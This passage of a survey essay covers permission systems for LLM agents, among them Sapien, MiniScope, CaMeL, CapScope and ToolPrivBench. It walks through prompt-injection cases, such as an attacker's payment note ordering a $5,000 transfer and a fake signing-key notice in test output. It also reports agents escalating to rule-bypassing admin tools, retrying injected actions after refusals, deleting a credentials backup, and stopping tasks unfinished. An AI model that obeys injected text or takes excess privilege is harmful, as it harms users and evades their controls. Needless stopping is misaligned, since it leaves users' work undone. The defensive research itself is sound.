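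In these runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The low attack success rates therefore reflect how well the models wrote and updated the rules, not the solver's contribution. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which was written from the user's request. When that policy was left unchanged for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. The rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would reject malicious addresses and refuse unrestricted payments. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few of them to review.

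Progent handles the to-do list by letting a model read untrusted text and propose new permissions. Attackers who know this can write text that targets that model. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, again with automatic approval, and the attackers' success rate rose only slightly.

### The refund, and why a list of tools is not enough

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write the policy once, from the request and the tool documentation. The policy specifies how later results may affect what is allowed. *Sapien* develops an earlier suggestion by Tsai and Bagdasarian, who are among its co-authors, that policies should cover sequences of actions.

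Suppose that in the refund request, only Ben sent the user money last week, and he sent $40. Two months ago, an attacker, Eve, sent the user one cent, with an instruction in the payment description to send her $5,000. The agent reads the transaction history and obeys Eve's instruction.

Even the tightest list of allowed tools for this task must include `list_transactions` and `send_money`, and Eve's theft uses only these two. The list would stop the agent from sending email or deleting files, but it wouldn't protect the user's money. Fixed limits on the arguments wouldn't help much either, because the generator writes the policy before anyone has read the transaction history, so it can't fill in Ben's name or the $40.

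A Sapien policy can refer to values that the agent hasn't found yet. One for the refund could look like this:

```
list_transactions@tx .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_last_week))
```

The dot means "and then". The label `@tx` saves the result of the first call in a variable. Along with the policy, the model writes predicates, which are short Python functions that accept or reject a proposed argument. Here the first predicate searches `tx` for someone who paid the user in the past week, and the second searches it for a payment of the proposed amount in the same week.

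| Proposed call | List of allowed tools | Sapien policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ben $40 before reading the history | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send Eve $5,000 after reading it | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send Ben $5,000 after reading it | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send Ben $40 after reading it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Ben another $40 | Allowed | Blocked |

Eve's text is still in the transaction history, but the predicates compare only names, dates and amounts. No model reads her instruction when deciding what the agent may do. Progent could also restrict the payment to Ben, but its updating model would first have to read the history, including what Eve wrote.

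Eve has a better attack if she sent the user one cent last week. She would then count as someone who paid the user, and $40 would count as an amount from that week. Each predicate checks only one argument, so the policy doesn't require the name and the amount to come from the same transaction. A hijacked agent could send Ben's $40 to Eve. This is still theft, but she would get only $40, and only once, instead of $5,000, which is a large improvement over the list of tools.

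### How a Sapien policy works

Sapien builds its policies from regular expressions, a standard notation for describing patterns in sequences. Besides requiring one call to follow another, a policy can offer a choice between calls, let the agent repeat a call, or let it interleave two subtasks. If the user asks the agent to answer an email and look something up on the web, the steps of each subtask must stay in order, but the agent may switch between the subtasks at any point.

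Let $h$ be the sequence of calls so far and $L(\pi)$ the set of complete sequences that policy $\pi$ permits. The enforcer allows a new call $c$ if some continuation $w$ exists such that

$$h \cdot c \cdot w \in L(\pi)$$

After the call, the agent must be on a permitted path. It can choose among many such paths, which matters because nobody can predict its exact route.

When the agent repeats a call, that call's variable collects all the results. A policy can let the agent read any number of emails and then forward one from Acme, a supplier, provided it has read that email.

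Sometimes a call could at first belong to more than one part of the policy. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search words, so the agent's first search could belong to either. The enforcer keeps both possibilities, each with its own saved results. When the agent later forwards a message, the check for an Acme invoice succeeds under only one of them, and the enforcer drops the other.

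A policy can contain a hole for tasks that the request doesn't describe. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a particular web page, the first policy only lets it fetch that page. The agent then has Sapien fill the hole. Sapien puts the page's text into a new instruction, and the policy generator writes a policy for the listed tasks. If the page lists forwarding an invoice and emailing Alice a summary, the new policy permits forwarding one email and sending one new one, each to a fixed recipient.

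This means the generator reads a web page after all. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page, as if they had pasted its text into the request. Anyone who can edit the user's to-do list can add a malicious task without needing a prompt injection. This defence is good for a list that only the user can edit, but weaker for a request such as "follow the instructions in this notice", where the user may expect one kind of instruction and get another.

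Some conditions are too imprecise for ordinary code to check. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`, code can check that the agent read the file and is writing to Alice, but not whether the email summarises the file. The policy can leave that yes/no question to a language model that is given only the file and the proposed email. Text in the file might cause the model to answer yes incorrectly. Even then, the agent could send only one email, to Alice, after reading the file, because a yes doesn't override the rest of the policy.

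### Tests with a fully hijacked agent

Security tests usually plant injections and count how many succeed. A low count may mean that the policy is good, or that the model ignored the injections on its own. In the Progent tests, about 60% of the AgentDojo attacks failed without any defence.

Tiffany and colleagues removed this uncertainty by assuming that the attacker controls the agent. For each attack, they checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes/no question is answered yes, and that a hole permits everything if an attacker could have influenced the text that fills it. They trusted only one model, the policy generator, and only when its input was clean.

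The researchers ruled an attack out if the policy forbade a tool it needed. They counted an attack as successful if the policy allowed the benchmark's own attack sequence, or if a model acting as the attacker found another sequence that worked. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

The evaluation used 97 short tasks from AgentDojo, paired with attacker goals to make 949 attacks. It also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. Toolathlon has no attacks, so 212 were written for the evaluation. Two of the four models tested were from Google and two from Anthropic. In each run, the same model served as both agent and policy generator. Because of the cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all of Toolathlon, and all four models ran a random subset of 20 tasks with 40 attacks.

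| Attacks ruled out | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon subset, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon in full, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The figures on AgentDojo are high largely because of the attacks chosen. Many of them need a tool unrelated to the user's task, so even a plain list of tools rules out more than four in five. The Toolathlon attacks, like Eve's, use the task's own tools and data, and Sapien rules out about twice as many of them as the list does. On the subset of 40 attacks, the best and worst models differ by only nine. The full run of 212 attacks is a better guide to Toolathlon, and about 75 of them remained possible.

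Most of the remaining attacks concern the content the agent writes. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write this file, and code can't tell an honest summary from a dishonest one. Such cases, together with holes that an attacker could influence, made up 82% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In the other 16% on Toolathlon, Sapien could have expressed a tighter policy, but the generator wrote a loose one, for example by naming a directory instead of a file.

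Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks. On the Toolathlon subset, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. On the full suite, their success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy.

When Sapien did block a task, the generator had often guessed wrong about data it couldn't see. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". The list of tools also caused failures. For a to-do list that arrived by email, its generator withheld the tool for sending email because the user hadn't asked to send any, so the agent couldn't write the reply that the list called for. For the same task, Sapien left a hole and later allowed a reply to the sender only. These two benchmarks are not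 enough to show whether models infer permissions this well in general.

Sapien also makes tasks take longer. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. Depending on the model, the short AgentDojo tasks averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without a policy. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy.

These tests leave out tools that can run any Python program. Such a tool can do almost anything, and a predicate that looks at the program's text can't reliably determine what it will do. Tiffany and colleagues disabled this tool for all agents on Toolathlon, including those with no policy, and required Sapien to restrict which terminal commands an agent could run. AgentDojo has no tools of this kind. Coding agents use them constantly, so the results provide little evidence of how well Sapien would work for a coding agent.

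### One language model policing another

All three systems use a language model to generate the policy that restricts a language-model agent. This seems circular, because the policy generator can misunderstand a request or fall for a prompt injection, just as the agent can.

Tiffany and colleagues have two replies. The first is that the generator reads only the request and the tool documentation, so an attacker can't reach it. They compare this to a traditional program that works out which privileges it needs from the command that started it, gives up the rest, and only then processes data from the network. They claim only that the generator won't receive an injection, not that it could resist one. Their second reply is that writing a policy is a single, well-defined job, while an agent takes many steps and can drift further from the request with each one.

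The first reply is strong as long as its premises hold. One premise is that the request contains only the user's words. People often paste emails, error messages and web pages into their requests, and any attacker's text in them goes straight to the generator. Another premise is that the tool documentation is accurate. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent can use tools from many outside suppliers, each of whom writes its own tool descriptions. A malicious supplier could put instructions in those descriptions, where the generator is certain to read them. Sapien assumes that tools behave as documented, so somebody has to vet them before the agent uses them.

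Isolation also doesn't make the generator an independent check on the agent's understanding. In every Sapien test the same model did both jobs, so it could misread a request in the same way both times, and the policy would permit the mistake. Tiffany and colleagues allow for an attacker who has tampered with the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but they assume that the generator's are sound. Protection against that attacker therefore requires running the two jobs on separate copies of the weights. Using different models would also help with shared misreadings, although they may still make some of the same mistakes.

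An isolated generator has to guess about everything it can't read, and the three systems handle this differently. Conseca lets the generator read whatever the developer trusts. Progent shows the updating model whatever the agent finds and relies on approval to catch bad expansions of the agent's permissions. Sapien lets the generator read new text only when the request sends the agent to that text for further tasks. Progent can adapt to the most surprises, but it's also the most exposed, because any email or web page the agent opens might influence the policy.

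Not all products that use the idea keep the isolation. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google Cloud now uses the Conseca design in its platform for business agents. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, however, a language model checks each proposed tool call while the agent is working. It compares the call with the user's request and with rules that administrators have written in plain English. The model also receives the chat history, so it may read an attacker's text if any is in there. Unlike the original Conseca, this design can take account of what has happened during the task, but the argument that an attacker has no way in does not apply to it. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a Conseca setting that is closer to the original and is off by default. It generates a policy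 from the user's prompt and enforces it.

### Misstated, vague and harmful requests

A policy based on the request can be no better than the request. Tiffany and colleagues exclude three kinds of bad request from Sapien's scope.

If a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file by mistake, the policy will permit the deletion because the user requested it. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate mechanism that asks the user to confirm unusual or risky actions. They add that the request alone can't determine which actions need confirmation, since that depends on how reversible the action is and how much risk the user accepts.

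Other requests are harmful. If a user asks for help with a scam email, Sapien will write a policy that allows sending it. Content moderation and the model's safety training have to prevent this. Shi and colleagues likewise assume that the user means well.

The most common problem is probably that requests are vague. When an inbox holds messages from two people called Bob, a request to "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Almost any email operation could be part of "handle my inbox", so Sapien writes a broad policy that might permit harmful calls. The request to tidy up a directory, which led three coding agents to delete a backup containing credentials, was also vague.

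Tiffany and colleagues propose that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user what they meant before it writes the policy. That would help with the two Bobs, where one question is enough. But someone who says "handle my inbox" may be unable to list the necessary steps, and may be using an agent to avoid working them out. Those steps become clear only once the agent looks at the job and decides how to do it.

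## Deriving permissions from the agent's own plan

The strongest argument for deriving permissions from the plan is that software can look up the permissions each step requires instead of guessing them from the user's words. For the goal "Handle my inbox", a plan might be to search for unread messages, open the ones from colleagues, move newsletters to a folder and draft two replies. The lookup is possible because each step is an operation that the mail service already recognises.

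The user can also check the plan before the agent acts. Most people would notice "delete messages" in a plan to summarise their email, even though few could write an access policy for their own mailbox.

In the simplest version, one component of the agent writes the plan and another carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes plans that list the tool each step requires, and recommends giving the second component only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to add up some costs with a calculator and then email the total, the agent can't send email while it is still calculating.

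Deriving permissions from the agent's plan works when each tool has its own permission. Many services instead bundle permissions into scopes, like GitHub's `repo`, so someone has to find the scopes that cover the plan while granting as little extra access as possible.

### MiniScope: covering a plan with scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Their system works with services that use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. The agent starts with no permissions, and the system then works as follows:

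1. MiniScope takes from each service's public documentation a list of the methods (the calls the service offers) that each scope allows.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope allows everything another does and more, the broader scope goes above the narrower one.
3. The agent submits its plan as a graph of tool calls.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers those calls, keeping any scopes the user has already granted.
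5. The user approves the new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them.
6. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credential only if the call is allowed. The agent never holds that credential, so it can't obtain it with a harmless plan and then use it for something else.

No language model takes part in steps 4 and 6. For step 4, let $x_s$ be 1 if the grant includes scope $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $c(s)$ be the scope's cost, and let $M(s)$ be the methods it allows, as before. The solver minimises

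$$\sum_{s} c(s)\, x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \,:\, e \in M(s)} x_s \geq 1 \ \text{ for every planned call } e$$

The condition is that each planned call falls within at least one chosen scope. Zhu and colleagues base the penalty for a scope on the number of methods it allows.

### A calendar example worked by hand

Suppose a calendar service has eight methods and four scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
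|---|---|---|
| Availability | Check free times | 1 |
| Viewer | List events, open an event, read attachments | 3 |
| Editor | List events, open an event, create, change and delete events | 5 |
| Owner | All of the above, and share the calendar | 8 |

A user asks for an hour with Ana next week. The agent plans to check free times, list the week's events and create a new event. Only the Editor and Owner roles allow it to create events. Owner covers the whole plan and has a weight of 8. Editor covers everything except checking free times, which Availability covers, and these two roles have a combined weight of 6. The solver therefore selects Editor and Availability.

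Zhu and colleagues use a solver because the simpler rule of taking the narrowest scope for each call can fail whenever several scopes allow the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Here, that rule would add Viewer for listing events, although Editor already allows it, and the agent could then read attachments unnecessarily.

The narrowest grant that covers the plan still allows six methods when the plan needs three. The agent could delete every event in the calendar, because this service has no scope that allows creating events but not deleting them.

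If the plan also includes reading an attachment, the three narrow scopes together cost 9, so the solver chooses Owner, which costs 8 and lets the agent share the calendar with anyone. This is the wrong choice because the three narrow scopes allow only seven different methods. The sum is 9 because it counts listing and opening events twice, since both Viewer and Editor allow them. Counting each method once would fix the error, as would a higher cost for sharing. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute their own cost model. Xu observes that they don't discuss whether the optimum is unique.

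Counting the methods a scope allows also ignores how much data each method can reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading a user's events, including private ones, ranks as narrower than the scope for reading public events, because the public scope allows more methods.

### How well MiniScope performed

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. For comparison, they gave several language models the same plans and asked them for the least-privileged scopes. Proprietary models chose the same scopes as MiniScope 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The best model, GPT-5 (2025), allowed on average only 3–12% more methods than MiniScope.

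The comparison used MiniScope's own answer as the standard, so it could not have exposed a fault in MiniScope's cost model. It also started from finished plans, so it measured how well each system covers a plan, but not whether the plan was good. The solver is faster, though. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, while asking GPT-5 could take longer than the task itself.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six with more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its access was presented as read-only in the interface, but the scopes allowed it to change and delete email. A connector's tools are a fixed list, so this use of MiniScope doesn't depend on an agent's plan.

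In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. One simulated user, played by a language model, had to confirm requests a quarter as often as it would have if each method had needed its own permission.

MiniScope relies on these confirmations to stop prompt injection. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about next week's event. The email contains instructions to delete it after replying and to add the deletion to the agent's plan. The agent adds it, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete messages. The user can refuse, but was expecting a second prompt because replying requires permission to send. The attack fails only if the user notices the word "delete". If the user had already granted that scope permanently, there would be no prompt. Zhu and colleagues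 explicitly exclude attacks that stay within granted scopes.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

If an agent's plan is final before it reads an email, an injection in the email can't make it add a malicious step. Del Rosario and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An injection may still corrupt the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to summarise a company report from the web and email the summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the web page can put a phishing message into that email.

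CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, also protects the data. One model writes the plan as a program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. As Zhou and Zhang describe, an interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks each tool call against a policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the latest supplier quote to whoever asked for it in Monday's meeting. In simplified form, the program could be:

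```
notes   = read_file("monday-notes.txt")
address = extract(notes, "address of the person who asked for the quote")
quote   = latest_file("quotes/")
send_email(to=address, attachment=quote)
```

The plan lists every operation before the agent opens a file: one file to read, one folder to search and one email to send. Text in the notes can't add another operation. It could make the second model extract an attacker's address, but the interpreter records that `address` came from the notes. A policy can therefore block sending the quote to an address from that source, or require the user's approval.

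The 2025 experiments on CaMeL are now mainly of historical interest. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String* that these experiments covered web and email agents but not coding agents. Zhou and Zhang describe several later systems that extend the approach. One, multi-CaMeL, applies it to several agents, with separate channels for instructions and tool data, so that one agent's data never becomes another's instructions. Another, LLMbda, defines mathematically how restrictions on data carry over into conversations and generated code, and includes machine-checked proofs that protected inputs can influence outputs only in permitted ways.

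Other successors deal with cases where a policy blocks the program. Prudentia gives the planner the policies and data restrictions in advance so it can avoid steps that would need approval. APPA checks calls before running them and lets the agent continue in an isolated branch after a refusal.

### CapScope: a limit predicted before the agent reads the code

A coding agent can't write its whole program in advance, because it has to read the code before it knows what to change. But it can predict roughly which files and commands the job will involve, and Bouras and colleagues base their system, CapScope, on this prediction.

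A language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts what the agent will need to read, write and run. Ordinary code turns the prediction into permissions, such as writing anywhere under `src/` or running the test program `pytest`, and freezes them before the agent opens a file. Bouras and colleagues call these permissions the task's ceiling. Nothing the agent reads later can raise it, though a user could approve an extra permission during the work. The researchers turned this option off for their tests.

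The limit applies to the whole task, and each sub-agent gets only a part of it. A lead agent delegates the work, asking for a set of permissions $C'$ for each sub-agent. If $D$ is the task's limit, the sub-agent receives

$$C'' = \{\, c' \in C' : c' \preceq c \ \text{ for some } c \in D \,\}$$

where $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ permits the same kind of action as $c$ on the same targets or fewer. Requests outside the limit drop out. The lead agent can delegate permissions it may not use itself, so it can hold read-only access and still give a sub-agent permission to edit code.

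In one example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an official-looking notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with a replacement key to put in `src/auth/keys.py`. Anyone with the attacker's key could then forge logins. A single policy for the whole task would allow this edit, since the fix requires writing under `src/`. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the notice can run tests but can't write files.

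Bouras and colleagues ran five small Python repair tasks with attacks in five places, such as the README, source comments and test output. They ran each combination of task and attack location three times under each of four sets of permissions, with the same model and division of work between agents throughout.

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
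| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Fitting the policy to the task helped, but dividing the permissions among the agents helped much more. The model was no better at recognising attacks under CapScope. It attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs. In most of those it kept trying after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Injected text can influence how the lead agent describes a subtask and which permissions it requests, and CapScope allows those requests if they are within the task's limit.

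Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the prediction had left out permission to write source code. In two others, the sub-agent running the tests found the right edit, but it never reached the sub-agent that could write it. The remaining three passed their tests but ran out of time. The evaluation used only five small bugs and one model, so it gives little evidence of how often such a prediction would be wrong on a large project. CapScope also doesn't control what a permitted command does. `pytest` runs the project's own code, and commands such as `grep` can read files outside the agent's permitted folders, so the agent still needs a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what programs can reach).

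### Signing the approved plan

A service that receives a call from an agent usually can't tell what the user approved, so several proposals put the approved limits in the credential. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the user signs a mandate with a passkey, the device-based login that many websites accept. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. The agent's later requests include a fingerprint of the mandate, which ties each action to a specific approval.

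Each token in *AgentCap* (2026) covers a single action on a single resource for a declared purpose, with a limited number of calls and an expiry time. An agent can pass a token to another agent only for the same action and resource, and can't extend the token's limits. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares the purpose, so the agent can't write its own. The system checks that the declared resources and actions are within the permissions already granted, which means a declaration can narrow those permissions but not widen them.

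A signed credential can still omit part of what the user agreed to. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the credential only grants permission to send mail, the mail service will also accept it when the agent addresses the summary to Bob. Even a signature that covers everything the user agreed to proves only that someone approved the plan, not that the task required it.

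### An exact grant for the wrong plan

The main objection to deriving permissions from plans is that a plan may need more access than the task does. If an agent plans to download a whole mailbox to find one message, MiniScope will calculate exactly the permissions for downloading a mailbox. The solver removes permissions that the plan doesn't need, but it can't determine that a search would have found the message. As Zhou and Zhang put it, presenting only one plan confuses the permissions of the plan with those of the task.

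They propose that the agent should take permissions into account while it chooses a plan. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve goal $g$ to at least quality $q$, let $R(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $F$ be the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad R(\pi) \subseteq F$$

If several plans qualify, the agent compares how much access each needs, how much it discloses, what it costs, and how much effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result, or ask the user what they meant. Some comparisons have no single answer. For example, one plan may need access to sensitive local files while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the user both plans in this case.

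The condition is useful only if $F$ comes from somewhere other than the plan. A system that computes the grant from whatever plan the agent submits will always satisfy the condition, including for the mailbox download. The grant could instead come from the user's request, earlier approvals or limits that people set in advance. Plan selection therefore makes plan-derived permissions depend on one of the other positions.

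### How often agents choose too much privilege

The objection would matter little if agents usually chose plans that need little access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduced ToolPrivBench to measure whether they do. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and three have broader access or bypass safeguards. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds.

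In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried the normal enrolment tool and received a message that the service was briefly unavailable and that it should retry. It switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed every enrolment rule. Two other ordinary tools were available, and the tool it tried first would have worked on the next attempt.

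A model counted as over-privileged if it used one of the powerful tools before trying all three ordinary ones. Of the six models that did so in more than 30% of scenarios, Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The strongest models tested have since been succeeded by newer ones, so these rates are not a guide to the best current agents.

General safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, didn't reliably teach them to choose tools with fewer privileges for harmless ones. The researchers tested two small models that had learned to refuse harmful tasks. One of them, a version of Qwen2.5, became much less willing to do harm, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

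For an agent that plans before it acts, the most relevant figure is how often it picks a powerful tool as its first choice. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the benchmark on eight models and found first-choice rates between 0.2% and 12.9%. This suggests that initial plans may include fairly few powerful tools, at least when suitable ordinary tools are available, and that the problem lies in what agents do after something goes wrong. If permissions were derived from the original plan, an agent that tried to use an administrator's tool after an error would have to ask for permission.

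The same experiment showed that the benchmark's main score can be too lenient. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool if the model has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on this measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

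One possible remedy is to tell the agent how much privilege each tool carries. Access control researchers have long proposed charging people more for riskier permissions, and Parkinson and colleagues adapted the idea by adding a short note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The agent had no budget to spend and could ignore the note. They compared this with an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure, and with both together. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, show the pattern:

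| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the benchmark's score, but mostly by changing the order in which the model tried its tools. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without notes, it moved to a powerful tool after a single error. With notes, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

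The content of the notes made a difference. Notes in the same format about response times didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any model and increased them in two. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the effect remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the values in the notes with random numbers. A malicious tool supplier could provide values more misleading than random ones, so the notes have to come from someone else.

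GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, finished more tasks without a powerful tool when they had only the instruction than when they had the combination. Claude rarely escalated in any condition, but with nothing extra it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is safe but leaves the user's task unfinished.

### Training agents to use less

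*When Lower Privileges Suffice* also tested a training method on three small Qwen models. The models were first trained on examples of good tool choices, then practised with a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools and −1 for using a powerful one too early. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. The models received 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one, so the training may have taught some of the same delay that the privilege notes produced.

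In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks that involved running commands and calling tools. They rated every action on six scales, including whether it changed data, touched secrets or had lasting effects. For each task, they set a limit on each scale at the highest rating the task needed, and they reduced the model's reward when it exceeded that limit.

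On 500 tasks held back from training, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess privilege rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Much of this gain came from the model finishing more tasks. Attempts that succeeded with excess privilege fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, which is a large relative drop but a small part of the 34-point improvement. Tu and Tu reported results from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two runs reached about 86%, compared with 97.63% for the best.

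The training did not carry over to ToolPrivBench at first. Without a least-privilege instruction, the model made over-privileged choices in 45.0% of scenarios, almost the same as the 45.2% before training. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark's style, and the rate fell to 38.05%. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege lowered it to 26.65%.

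## Granting access on request: just-in-time access and break-glass

An agent's plan covers the work it expects to do, but the agents in ToolPrivBench mostly turned to powerful tools after something unexpected went wrong. Similarly, until the GitHub assistant reads the log of its failing build, nobody knows whether the fault is in the program, the build settings or a package from another repository. A grant computed beforehand has to cover all three or risk missing the right one.

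Just-in-time access avoids having to guess in advance which permissions a task will need. The agent starts with almost none and requests each one when a step requires it, by which time it can name the repository, file and operation. It then holds the permission only briefly. With standing access, by contrast, the holder keeps a permission whether or not it is in use. If an administrator needs a powerful role for two hours a week but holds it permanently, an attacker who takes over the account can also use that role during the other 166 hours.

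*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that standing access suits agents poorly because the tools, objects or sub-agents a task will require aren't known in advance. The paper describes a design in which the system that issues credentials examines the proposed call, including its arguments, timing and the chain of delegation behind it. That system therefore has more information than a policy generator that reads only a request or a plan.

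The agent also needs a credential to request access. The design uses a separate identity credential, which proves which program is asking but doesn't authorise any action. If that credential also gave access to everything the agent might later need, the agent would in effect have standing access.

### How administrators borrow a role

Companies have long used just-in-time access for human administrators, under the name privileged access management. Microsoft's version is Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Entra. It works roughly like this:

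1. The company makes an administrator eligible for a role. As Microsoft explains, an eligible person has to activate the role before using it, while someone with an active assignment has its privileges already.
2. When the need arises, the administrator requests activation and types a reason. PIM can also demand a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
3. If the role requires approval, the request waits until an approver accepts it.
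4. The administrator uses the role for a limited time. PIM can notify others that someone has activated it.
5. The permissions expire. Periodic access reviews check whether the person should remain eligible.

Other privileged-access products also record the session for later inspection and issue a temporary credential, so the administrator never learns a lasting password. Microsoft's list of PIM features includes notifications and access reviews, but not session recording.

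PIM limits how long someone holds a role, but not what the role contains. An administrator who activates a broad role to change one setting can use all of its permissions until it expires. The footprint $A(F)$ is the same size but lasts for less time. Microsoft advises people to request access to the fewest resources they need, which assumes they know what those are. An experienced administrator usually knows, but an agent has to infer it. Just-in-time access therefore delays the choice of permissions to a better moment, but doesn't determine which permissions to grant.

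### Breaking the glass

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may not have time to wait for approval, so hospitals let clinicians override the normal access rules. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. The override is called break-glass access after fire alarms behind a glass cover, which anyone can set off but not without being noticed.

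The traditional method is to prepare a powerful spare account and keep its details on a printed page or a smart card. Staff monitor the account for use and clean up afterwards. Opening it for one urgent task, however, releases everything the account can do. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, proposed overriding individual permissions instead. They say that a policy $p$ refines a policy $p'$, written $p \sqsubseteq p'$, when $p'$ allows every sequence of actions that $p$ allows. If $p_{\text{reg}}$ is the regular policy, the possible emergency policies are

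$$L = \{\, p : p_{\text{reg}} \sqsubseteq p \ \text{ and } \ p \neq p_{\text{reg}} \,\}$$

Each emergency policy allows everything the regular policy does and more. Designated people switch emergency policies on and off. When a request arrives, the enforcer tries the regular policy first, then the active emergency policies, starting with those closest to the regular policy. The first policy that allows the request applies, along with its obligations, such as detailed logging or a message to the administrator.

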